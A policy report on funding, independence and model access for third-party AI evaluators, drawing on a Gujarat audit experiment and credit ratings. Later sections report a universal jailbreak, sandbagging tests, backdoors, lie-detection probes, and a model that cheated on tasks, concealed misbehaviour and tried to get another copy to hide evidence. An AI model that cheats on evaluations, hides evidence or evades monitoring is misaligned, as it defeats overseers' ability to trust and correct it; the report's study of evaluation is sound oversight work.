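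The rules already included safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify any that cheated, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants paid about $480 on average for an audit and could get one for as little as $200. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

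Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit this kind of audit. They randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 plants served as the control group and continued to hire their own auditors.

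| New rule | How it worked | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The researchers picked the auditor, and the plant had to use it | Shopping for a lenient auditor |
| Fixed fee from a central pool | About $900 per audit, enough for the tests and a small profit | Payment by the plant; fees too low for real measurements |
| Repeat checks | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings, chosen at random, without warning | Invented readings |
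| Accuracy pay (second year only) | About $1,050 for the more accurate half of auditors, $800 for the next quarter, $700 for the last quarter | No reward for careful work |

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at a sample of control plants. These showed what auditors did when they didn't expect to be checked.

The control auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who makes up a number has no reason to make it especially low, so the auditors reported some clean plants as dirtier than they were.

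Across all pollutants, auditors in the control group falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some cheating continued, and a suspicious number of readings still fell just below the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 active in 2010. These firms reported more pollution, and told the truth more often, at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore can't be explained by more honest firms joining the experiment.

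About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at control plants. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Truthful reports probably led the dirtiest plants to cut pollution because the regulator was most likely to punish those plants. According to its records, the regulator threatened to close a plant, or cut off its utilities, in more than 70% of cases where readings exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where they were only slightly over.

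The size of the effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty control plants. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14. They tentatively estimate that the new system costs $1,300 per plant and brings a benefit of $7,300, but both figures rest on strong assumptions.

### Why the result may not carry over to AI

The experiment applied all the rules to every plant in the new system, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each rule depends on the others. Without checks, auditors could keep a higher fee and still invent numbers. With checks alone, auditors who wanted a client's next contract would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment alone would fail if the fee didn't cover the tests.

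The decision rule from the start of the report shows how they combine. The evaluator there, with no legal protection, was $150,000 short of choosing rigorous work. Suppose a funder rechecks one test in five and always recognises a light one. The penalty for a light test would have to be $750,000 to close the gap. If the funder also guarantees the evaluator's later work, which removes $100,000 of the gap, a penalty of $250,000 is enough. (These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones.)

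Two findings from Gujarat suggest that checks and accuracy pay mattered, and these are the hardest parts to copy for AI. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just when accuracy pay began. But all the auditors in the new system started on accuracy pay at once, so something else could have caused the jump. Control auditors also became more accurate after a college had rechecked one of their plants.

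Two laboratories can measure the same chimney ten days apart with the same equipment, but two honest AI evaluators could get very different results. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ran from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted cheating. According to UK AISI, the international network of government institutes finished its first guidance on best practice only in July 2026.

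Paying for accuracy could do harm in AI evaluation. In Gujarat, this pay rewarded auditors whose readings matched the colleges'. An AI evaluator that found a hidden flaw the rechecker missed would look inaccurate and lose the bonus. It would be safer to check narrower things, such as whether the evaluator ran the tests it described and whether its transcripts support its scores.

A funder could also test evaluators by training a model with a deliberate flaw, mixing it in with ordinary assignments and seeing who reports the flaw. Duflo and colleagues cite theoretical work by David Rahman on a similar test, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. The AI test would measure an evaluator's skill and honesty together, although a planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one.

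Drawing lots also changes little when there are few evaluators to choose from, for example if only two organisations can properly test whether a model helps with biological weapons. Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in 2009, and more firms wanted to join the experiment than it could use. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that developers had done 68% of them themselves. The same few outsiders appeared repeatedly in the rest.

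Having few evaluators also has an advantage, because a developer that needs a credible outside test can't easily replace a strict evaluator. Each evaluator has to spend time learning a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where this learning takes a lot of time, and they think auditors may behave better in a market with few firms. But they add that US experience shows that even a very concentrated market doesn't guarantee reliable reports without supervision.

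### Credit ratings paid for by the borrower

Credit ratings are part of that experience. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debt, and the issuer (the borrower selling the debt) usually pays for the grade. Ratings are closer to AI evaluation than pollution readings are, because a few agencies dominate the market and a rating is a forecast that nobody can check with an instrument a week later.

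Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that found signs of inflated ratings. In one, Griffin and Tang (2011) studied a single agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from bundles of other debts. The agency's surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than the more business-minded team that rated them, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. Both teams worked for the same agency, so differences between agencies' methods are unlikely to explain the gap.

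Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose. A more generous rating method alone shouldn't make the gap grow with the value of the client. The study didn't assign payment at random, so its evidence is weaker than that from the Gujarat experiment, but it comes from a market that looks more like AI's.

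Attempts at reform mostly left issuers free to choose which agency rated them. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the agencies to agree to be paid upfront, which made it harder for an issuer to withhold a fee after a disappointing rating. Two years later the US Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to some ratings, but the final law required a study first, and issuers still choose their agencies.

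Making investors pay for credit ratings removes the issuer's influence, but few investors want to pay because they can learn a rating for free once someone else has bought it. A public report on an AI model's safety has the same problem, since customers and insurers can read it whether or not they helped fund it. That is a good reason to collect the money from developers or taxpayers and let somebody else choose the evaluator.

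### Four ways to route the money

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who picks the evaluator | How a developer could still apply pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common fund | Developers, by formula | The fund | Threaten to leave |
| Clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | A federal body | Stay out |
| Government funding | Taxpayers, or developers through compulsory fees | A public agency | Lobby politicians |
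| Multi-year contract | The developer | The developer, once every few years | Refuse to renew |

#### A common assessment fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies pay into a common fund run by an independent non-profit. The fund would choose assessors and pay them, so no money would pass directly from a developer to its evaluator. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate this at roughly $10 million to $50 million, which they say is similar to what large US companies pay their financial auditors.

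Five such companies would together contribute between $50 million and $250 million. METR told donors it could use about $15 million in 2026, so even $50 million would support several organisations of its size. The companies could afford this. Anthropic's expected investment alongside Accenture is at least $200 million a year, four times the largest contribution in this plan.

The fund would be more vulnerable than Gujarat's central pool, because the researchers there raised the money themselves and no plant could threaten to withdraw its share. If five developers contributed equally and one left after a harsh report, the fund would lose a fifth of its income. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about a voluntary pool financed by the audited companies. Contributions would be safer if companies committed to them several years ahead, or if a law required them.

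Who controls the fund also matters. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, to recruit the founding members and provide the initial money. They also want industry and civil society to have a say in how the non-profit runs the fund. Bak-Coleman, writing about the charities that finance evaluators today, asks whether routing money through a non-profit prevents influence. For this fund, the answer would depend on who appoints its board and whether a developer can veto an assessor. A developer may have a valid security objection to an assessor, but if it doesn't have to give reasons, it can keep vetoing assessors until it gets a lenient one.

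The plan would also rotate assessors after a set period, give them a protected channel for reporting interference, and sanction companies that retaliate. Rotation alone is unlikely to be enough, since Gujarat already had a three-year limit when its auditors were falsifying 29% of their readings. A fund that companies join voluntarily has few sanctions against a member beyond publicity and expulsion.

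#### A federal clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a US federal body that would accredit auditors, supervise them and assign them to developers. Developers that opted in would finance the system by paying fees to the clearinghouse, which would then pay auditors that the developers hadn't picked.

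Of the four arrangements, this comes closest to the Gujarat experiment, because a neutral body matches evaluators with developers. Accreditation can keep out people who don't know how to test a model, but it doesn't change what a competent auditor gains by being lenient. Gujarat's dishonest auditors were all certified, and their teams had to have scientific qualifications.

The bigger difference is that developers could choose not to take part. A company expecting a bad report could keep hiring its own evaluators, and staying out would hurt it only if customers noticed and cared. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends a stricter rule, under which regulators would require companies to fund evaluations without choosing the evaluator or influencing the result. It also advises phasing in requirements as the science of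 evaluation matures, which seems sensible because two good evaluators can still get very different answers.

Garcia and Siegel Singh chose supervised private auditors over direct government testing partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. Their clearinghouse would be exposed to the same influence, because an official could help or punish a company through the choice of auditor. Picking the auditor at random from a published list would make this harder, if the list were long enough.

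#### Government funding

A government can run its own institute, as the UK and US do, or give grants to outside evaluators, so that evaluators don't depend on developers for money. Fees can spare taxpayers part of the cost. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it licenses, and those companies cannot choose their inspectors or refuse to pay after a bad inspection. A similar fee on AI developers would avoid the main weakness of a voluntary fund, which is that developers can stop paying.

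Public money replaces one source of pressure with another, as the UK institute's change of name and focus showed. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* says that disclosure and recusal (stepping aside from a decision) can manage financial conflicts of interest, while political and ideological ones are harder to identify and contain. Several years' funding from more than one government would protect an evaluator better than a single annual budget, but it would help little if all the funders wanted the same companies to succeed.

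#### Multi-year contracts

The simplest change is for the developer to keep paying the evaluator but commit to doing so for several years. In the decision rule, the evaluator had $1 million of later work to lose. If half of that is already under a contract that the developer can't cancel, only $500,000 remains at risk, and the expected cost of an unwelcome finding falls from $100,000 to $50,000.

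This works best early in the contract. As the end approaches, the evaluator has less guaranteed work left and more reason to worry about renewal. One solution is a single long term with no renewal. Charnock and colleagues note that rotating evaluators can also reduce bias from familiarity. But each change of evaluator loses knowledge of the developer's systems, and an evaluator's staff may start looking for their next employer, possibly the developer, before the term ends.

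The contract would also have to set a minimum amount of work and prevent the developer from ending it early without paying. A three-year agreement protects the evaluator about as much as three one-year contracts if the developer can decide each year whether to order any tests.

### AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest

These arrangements may take years to build. In the meantime, evaluators have written rules for their existing relationships. According to Transluce's *Governance*, the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, published AEF-1 on December 4, 2025. AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations and includes a checklist to complete for each one.

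Section 2.2 prohibits the developer from exercising organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. More specific questions follow, including whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, helped develop the AEF-1 standard and has published an account of how it complies. It asks some companies to cover the cost of a test and refuses funding for other tests. It states in every public report whether the company paid, and it never accepts money that depends on the results. AEF-1 thus allows the developer to pay as long as the evaluator discloses the payment and the developer doesn't gain control. The standard doesn't address the developer's power to hire a more lenient evaluator next time.

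The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter from September 2026, is stricter in one respect. It says embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies. Accenture would find this condition hard to meet.

### Objections to AEF-1

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (December 3, 2026), Bak-Coleman says the standard is full of loopholes. He notes that it is about 19 pages long, while an international committee of medical journal editors fits its policy on about one page. He objects mainly to the checklist's specific questions. The general duty to disclose in section 2.4 is much broader, and whether several of his examples are loopholes depends on how seriously an evaluator takes that duty.

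#### Job offers and recent employers

Bak-Coleman rightly points out that the employment question uses the word "simultaneously", so someone who left the developer last month, or expects to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. The omission is odd, since the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

Some evaluators have had past or prospective work ties to the companies they assessed. One person on the team that assessed research acceleration at Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, but the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. A co-author of a Transluce report that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o had earlier consulted for OpenAI. Tom Cunningham, who had recently left OpenAI for METR, worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist didn't mention his old job.

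The general duty also worked in the first example, because Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosures. In Cunningham's case, the checklist didn't reveal a tie that many readers would want to know about. An evaluator can make up for a weak checklist by disclosing more than it requires, but readers can't count on every evaluator to do that.

A job offer is just as tempting after it is disclosed. Bak-Coleman cites the rules of two American heart associations, which let a panel member with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. An evaluator could likewise let a team member in job talks explain technical details while others decide what the report concludes. This would be difficult for a team as small as the one METR used at Anthropic, because losing any one member would badly weaken it.

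#### Competitors

Section 2.2 mentions only control by the "system provider", the company whose model is under test, so read literally, it would allow Anthropic to control an organisation that evaluates OpenAI. Bak-Coleman points to Goodfire, which OpenAI announced as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025.

Section 2.4 partly covers this case, since it would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. Bak-Coleman accepts this and says the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control. Section 2.2 does have a gap, but it is easy to fix because the AI Evaluator Forum's letter already says that frontier AI companies in general, not just the one under evaluation, shouldn't own or govern an embedded evaluator.

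#### Family and friends

Bak-Coleman illustrates several loopholes with a hypothetical brother and sister who start an AI company and ask their father to invest. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluator with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in the checklist would reveal any of these conflicts.

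Section 2.4 as a whole still seems to require the brother to disclose his sister's shares, even without a question about siblings, because they are clearly a potential conflict relevant to the evaluation. The example is better evidence that someone could complete the checklist and look independent than that the standard permits the arrangement.

A broader question would help. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for documenting the context of AI audits, includes a checklist question about what relationships exist between the auditors and the organisation under evaluation. This question covers siblings, old colleagues and job offers without listing them. But people will disagree about whether a friendship counts, and in a field this small, an evaluator who reported every acquaintance could make the important ones hard to spot.

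#### Donors with shares in AI companies

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 lets donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Section 2.2 doesn't prevent this, because a donor who owns shares in a developer isn't the developer. The rule on competitors' stakes doesn't either, because it covers only companies that own part of the evaluator. Only the general duty still applies, and an evaluator can't fulfil it without knowing what its donors own.

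Evaluators could solve much of this by asking donors about their holdings. A grant agreement could require donors who give above a certain amount to declare any substantial holding in a frontier developer, and the evaluator could list those holdings beside its findings. A large stake in the company under evaluation matters far more than a few shares inside a pension fund, so the threshold for declaring a holding should exclude trivial ones. Some donors might refuse and give their money elsewhere.

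#### Future access

The last objection is that AEF-1 cannot address an evaluator's hope of being invited back. A developer that makes no threats exercises no control under section 2.2, yet the evaluator may still soften a report to protect its chance of evaluating the next model. Disclosure helps very little, because nearly every contracted evaluator would have to disclose the same hope.

Evaluators who take no money can still depend on the developer for access. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, but its own tests depended on access that Anthropic provided for ten business days. *why ai evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes evaluators' position this way: "We are their subordinate and depend on access to their APIs." (An API is the interface through which outsiders send requests to a model.) That description is too harsh for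 evaluators with enough public standing that shutting them out would hurt the developer.

Even so, Bak-Coleman is right that a standard written by evaluators can't fix this. The promise of access has to come from the developer or from a law that binds it. A multi-year contract could guarantee access to every major model released during its term, and a common fund could make the same guarantee a condition of membership. Either would need to specify the kind of access, or a developer could comply by offering only the chat window available to any customer.

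## Access to models: what each level lets an evaluator find

An evaluator who can use only the public version of a model will struggle to learn what the model can do. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the product's safeguards can hide a dangerous ability, and that usage limits can prevent the evaluator from repeating a test often enough to get a reliable figure. The model is also already on sale, so any warning comes late.

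Access affects whether a rigorous test is worth attempting at all. In the earlier decision rule, rigorous work was worth $300,000 to the evaluator and cost it $450,000 in labour and risk. Suppose better access raises the value of the result to $400,000 and halves the $150,000 of extra labour. The costs fall to $375,000, and the evaluator goes ahead without any indemnity. But if holding the developer's secrets also raises the chance of a $10 million legal loss from 2% to 2.5%, the costs climb back to $425,000 and the evaluator declines. (These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones.)

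### Which questions each level can answer

Black-box access can be enough to show that something is possible. For example, one working attack proves that a model's safeguards can fail. UK AISI's experts found a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that got the model to produce harmful cybersecurity content across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. According to OpenAI, the experts then used a coding agent to build software that kept the attack going over long conversations.

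A failure to find anything is much weaker evidence. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and METR could not set that bound from the results. Results also depend on the computing budget. When UK AISI raised the budget in its hacking tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. An evaluator limited to 10 million tokens would have underestimated the danger.

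Reasoning traces help an evaluator interpret a reassuring result. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, if it understood that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but its traces showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of those samples, compared with none of the comparison samples. That makes the result less reassuring, since the model may behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test. A version without refusal training lets the evaluator see whether a model that declined a request was unwilling or unable to fulfil it.

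Some evaluators also get the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next token. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 tries. An evaluator who samples 1,000 replies has a 37% chance of never seeing it, and would need about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it. With the probabilities, the evaluator can read the 0.1% directly. Longer answers are harder to measure this way, because the model can word them in many ways. Evaluators who may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples, can bring out abilities that safety training suppressed but did not remove.

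With white-box access, an evaluator can search the network's internal activity for aims that the model's answers don't reveal. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an exercise in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective. A team with the model's weights and training data found it, but a team with only black-box access did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the exercise can't show which made the difference.

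Researchers disagree about where black-box access ends. Charnock and colleagues count reasoning traces and model versions without refusal training as black-box, because neither exposes the network's internals. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) treat raw reasoning traces as grey-box in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol could fit either label, so evaluators need to list what they received.

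### Three access levels and the EU Code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, calls on the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. It lists three standards that could count as appropriate: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. The Code doesn't specify what each involves, so Charnock and colleagues propose an access level (AL) for each.

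| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Inputs and outputs, reasoning traces, checkpoints, versions without refusal training, filters on or off | AL1 plus fine-tuning, token probabilities, sampling settings, filter responses | AL2 plus full access to internal activity and filters, and fine-tuning towards any goal |
| Information | System prompt, tools, outline of training topics, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | AL1 plus methods of internal tests and non-public settings | AL2 plus full internal test reports, contents of training data, design of agent software |
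| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| Might suit | Minor updates, low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

This mapping is Charnock and colleagues' reading of the Code, and parts of it are inferred. Under the Code, companies should let outsiders study the least protected versions of a model, with reasoning traces, when they monitor it after release. The researchers infer that evaluators should get the same access before release, since the security risks are similar, but a company could read the text more narrowly. The researchers also warn that meeting "best practice" may not be enough to comply.

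Time is the easiest part of access to check, and evaluators often get less than the 20 business days that the Code considers appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. A year later, METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks (METR, 2026). In a short window, evaluators tend to rely on tests they already have, because they have little time to design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. During a long window, the developer may keep changing the model, so that the evaluators study a version quite unlike the one it releases.

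Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is clearly within companies' reach. OpenAI has previously given outsiders access to token probabilities and fine-tuning, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have shared several versions of their safeguards with government testers. AL3 is more speculative. Researchers have used white-box methods successfully on models with public weights, but as of January 2026 outside evaluators had not piloted them on a closed model.

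An evaluator who lacks one kind of access may be able to use another. Token probabilities partly make up for a short testing window because the evaluator then needs fewer samples. But Charnock and colleagues doubt that the different kinds of access can generally replace one another. A backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when it meets a secret trigger, may be very hard to find with black-box access, even for someone who has the whole training dataset.

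### Is black-box access enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, by Stephen Casper and colleagues (2024), is the best-known paper on how much access evaluators need. It argues that evaluators with only black-box access can try few inputs, and that their choice of inputs biases the result. They may also misidentify what caused an output because they don't know how the model works. The paper therefore recommends giving evaluators white-box access and information about how the developer built the model.

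Evaluators now get more access than they did then. According to OpenAI, METR and Apollo Research have used reasoning traces in evaluations of its models since GPT-5. But evaluators' job has become harder because models now work through long tasks with tools and sometimes recognise when they are being tested. Goyal and colleagues have since asked how much access an audit needs, and whether an evaluator could make up for missing access with more of something else.

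#### How the November 2026 study worked

Goyal and colleagues varied the auditor's access, data, and compute. Access ranged from the model's final answer back through its internal layers. Data meant the number of queries the auditor could make, not training data. Compute meant the size of the auditor's probe, a small neural network that carried out the audit. The researchers trained probes on cases where they knew the right answer, tested them on new cases, and ran every combination of resources 64 times.

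| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| How differently does the model treat two groups? | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | Average error of the estimate |
| Did the developer report the model's real response? | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | AUROC |
| Is the model's reply a lie? | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | AUROC |

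AUROC is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen lie (or faked response) as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest response. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

In the fairness task, the auditor had to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups:

Δ = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|

Extra access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs, so the auditor mostly needs enough outputs to measure it. In a simple comparison of averages, going from 4 queries to 100 cuts the random error to about a fifth.

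The manipulation task imitated a developer who cheats by answering a different question. For example, an auditor asks how a lending model treats one applicant, and the developer sends back the model's response to a similar applicant with the opposite outcome. An auditor who saw only the yes-or-no answer did no better than chance, however many queries it made and however large its probe. Seeing the model's raw score raised AUROC by 0.08 on average, seeing the layer nearest the output added 0.06, and seeing the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and a larger probe rarely helped.

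Goyal and colleagues tested lie detection on existing transcripts in which language models had either told the truth about a statement or followed an instruction to deceive. They gave the probe the question and the reply but not the instruction. Access to the internal layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added at most 0.01. Making the probe 25 times larger raised AUROC by at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts.

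#### The exchange rate

Goyal and colleagues compared combinations of resources that gave the same audit quality to measure how much of one resource made up for a lack of another, which they call an exchange rate. In lie detection, 100 transcripts with one internal layer scored 0.92, while 3,000 transcripts with no internal layers scored 0.90. On average, then, adding that layer helped more than a thirtyfold increase in transcripts. With both the layer and 3,000 transcripts, the probe reached 0.98.

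The rate varied a lot between models. The probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma from the text of the replies alone, but only 0.78 on Mistral, where extra transcripts could make up for the missing layers. A rule based on Gemma would therefore give someone auditing Mistral too little access. In the manipulation task, no number of queries helped an auditor limited to yes-or-no answers. This fits Charnock and colleagues' warning about backdoors, but the other two tasks suggest that they were too pessimistic about substitution in general.

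These results could help evaluators negotiate access. A developer that won't give full access to its model might agree to share activity from one layer, which would probably reveal far less than sharing the weights. If the audit concerns fairness, the evaluator could ask for more queries instead of using its bargaining power to get access to internals.

White-box access can also create false confidence. With full access and the most data, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds. On one of those kinds, where models under pressure chose a different answer than in neutral conditions, the Llama and Mistral probes did slightly worse than chance. Adding transcripts often made this problem worse, probably because the probes learned details of the original lies that didn't apply elsewhere. An evaluator who finds no lies with such a probe may have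 learned little about whether the model lies for its own reasons.

The exact figures are unlikely to carry over to frontier models. Two of the tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs each, and the lies came from a benchmark. The contour plots show the best of 64 runs, which makes a typical audit look easier than it is. The study doesn't cover fine-tuning or direct work with the weights, and its "compute" excludes the large token budgets that mattered so much in UK AISI's hacking tests.

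### GPT-5.6 Sol: more access but no reliable number

For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had much more access than a customer would get. The "railfree" version made it less likely that safeguards would hide an ability. OpenAI's set-up guide helped METR run the model in software suited to it, and the raw chain of thought let METR see the model's reasoning. METR still did not get a reliable estimate of the model's time horizon.

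The measurement problems came from the small number of long tasks and the model's cheating. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's test suite take a person eight hours or longer, according to METR (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks that would have been most informative, in one case by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data for several long tasks, which made the resulting estimate especially uncertain. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator with identical access might have got different numbers.

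White-box access would not have given METR the long tasks it lacked. It might have helped METR detect cheating, but someone would still have had to decide how to count it. METR had faced the same problem with GPT-5.4, whose estimated time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after people reviewed the apparent successes.

Deeper access would matter more for judging whether the model had bad intentions. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol cheat and conceal misbehaviour, and OpenAI told METR about incidents during its own use of the model, including attempts to get another copy to hide evidence. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught and disclosed these problems, since it would probably catch worse ones too. That is partly fair, but clumsy concealment is easier to catch than skilful concealment. METR acknowledges that a later model with fewer visible faults might have learned to evade the monitoring.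 It says ordinary testing before release cannot rule this out, and that an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems to do so.

METR has since relied more on what developers tell it. Its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 drew mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff, which METR supplemented with its own tests. In November METR (2026) published its findings on Claude Mythos 5.2 but referred readers to a separate assessment, based on far more internal information, for its broader view of how much Anthropic had automated its research. The trend may continue, since METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. An evaluator can learn a great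 deal from a developer's own scores, but it must either trust them or check them.

### Why developers withhold access

Developers most fear a leak of a model's weights, because anyone who has them can run the model without its safeguards. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers copies of its LLaMA model, and the full model soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues cite this leak as an example of accidental exposure. Their project had Google's support and drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including evaluators and AI company staff.

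A rival can also copy a model without stealing its weights, through distillation: asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this. Outsiders can also learn about a model's design. Researchers have recovered part of a commercial language model through its ordinary programming interface, and access to token probabilities makes this easier.

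Developers also worry about leaks. An evaluator's notes on how to bypass a safeguard would be valuable to criminals, and anyone who steals an evaluator's password gains the evaluator's access. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time and can delay a launch.

Hurel and colleagues rate these dangers for each type of access. Permission to change a model's internals carries the highest risk overall, because an intruder could insert a backdoor or remove safety controls. Permission to read the internals carries a high risk of theft and accidental exposure. Ordinary querying is among the least risky types of access, although they still rate its jailbreak risk as high and its theft risk as medium. The ratings are expert judgements, and most of the incidents they are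 based on did not involve evaluators.

These dangers are a much better reason not to share weights the way Meta shared LLaMA's than to refuse all white-box work. A developer can let evaluators study a model's internal activity on the developer's servers or at its offices, without releasing the weights. Distillation is a weak reason to deny a vetted evaluator access to a public model, since any customer could attempt it. It is a better reason for caution with unreleased models and raw reasoning traces, which customers can't see.

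### Securing access, and what it costs small evaluators

To prevent theft, Hurel and colleagues recommend secure enclaves (isolated hardware for handling sensitive material) and systems from which nobody can export data. Evaluators should log in with hardware keys, get only the access their test requires, and lose it automatically when the test ends. Developers and evaluators would share other duties, such as screening staff, recording sessions and agreeing how quickly to report a breach. Contracts could require evaluators to destroy data afterwards and could include a safe harbor for good-faith research.

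Their proposal that contracts ban "distillation-style" logging could interfere with the evaluation. An evaluator has to keep transcripts to prove what it found, and a large set of transcripts looks much like the data someone would collect to copy the model. A contract would need to ban training on the transcripts while allowing the evaluator to store them securely as evidence.

In practice evaluators need many technical controls of their own, although Hurel and colleagues assign them all to the developer. METR allows access to most of its services only from approved devices, restricts which programs its computers can run, and monitors its systems for suspicious activity. New staff practise answering awkward questions, and METR warns them that even confirming it lacks access to something can reveal information. Outside experts advise METR on security, and it runs tests and audits at least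 once a year.

METR described these measures in February 2026. A month later, someone stole its key from a researcher's own server, which showed how much even an organisation with good central controls depends on what each employee sets up.

Neither METR nor Hurel and colleagues give a cost for all this. Suppose it is $200,000 a year (another invented figure), however many evaluations an organisation does. An organisation that does ten a year pays $20,000 for each. A newcomer that does only one pays $200,000 for it, which is more than the $150,000 of extra labour in the decision rule.

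Developers can use security requirements to exclude critics as well as to prevent theft. Hurel and colleagues suggest assessing an evaluator's security before granting access. This is reasonable for sensitive work, but a developer that both sets the requirements and decides who meets them can reject any evaluator it dislikes. Hurel and colleagues also propose joint security standards. If an independent body checked evaluators against such a standard, a small organisation could pass once and show the result to every developer.

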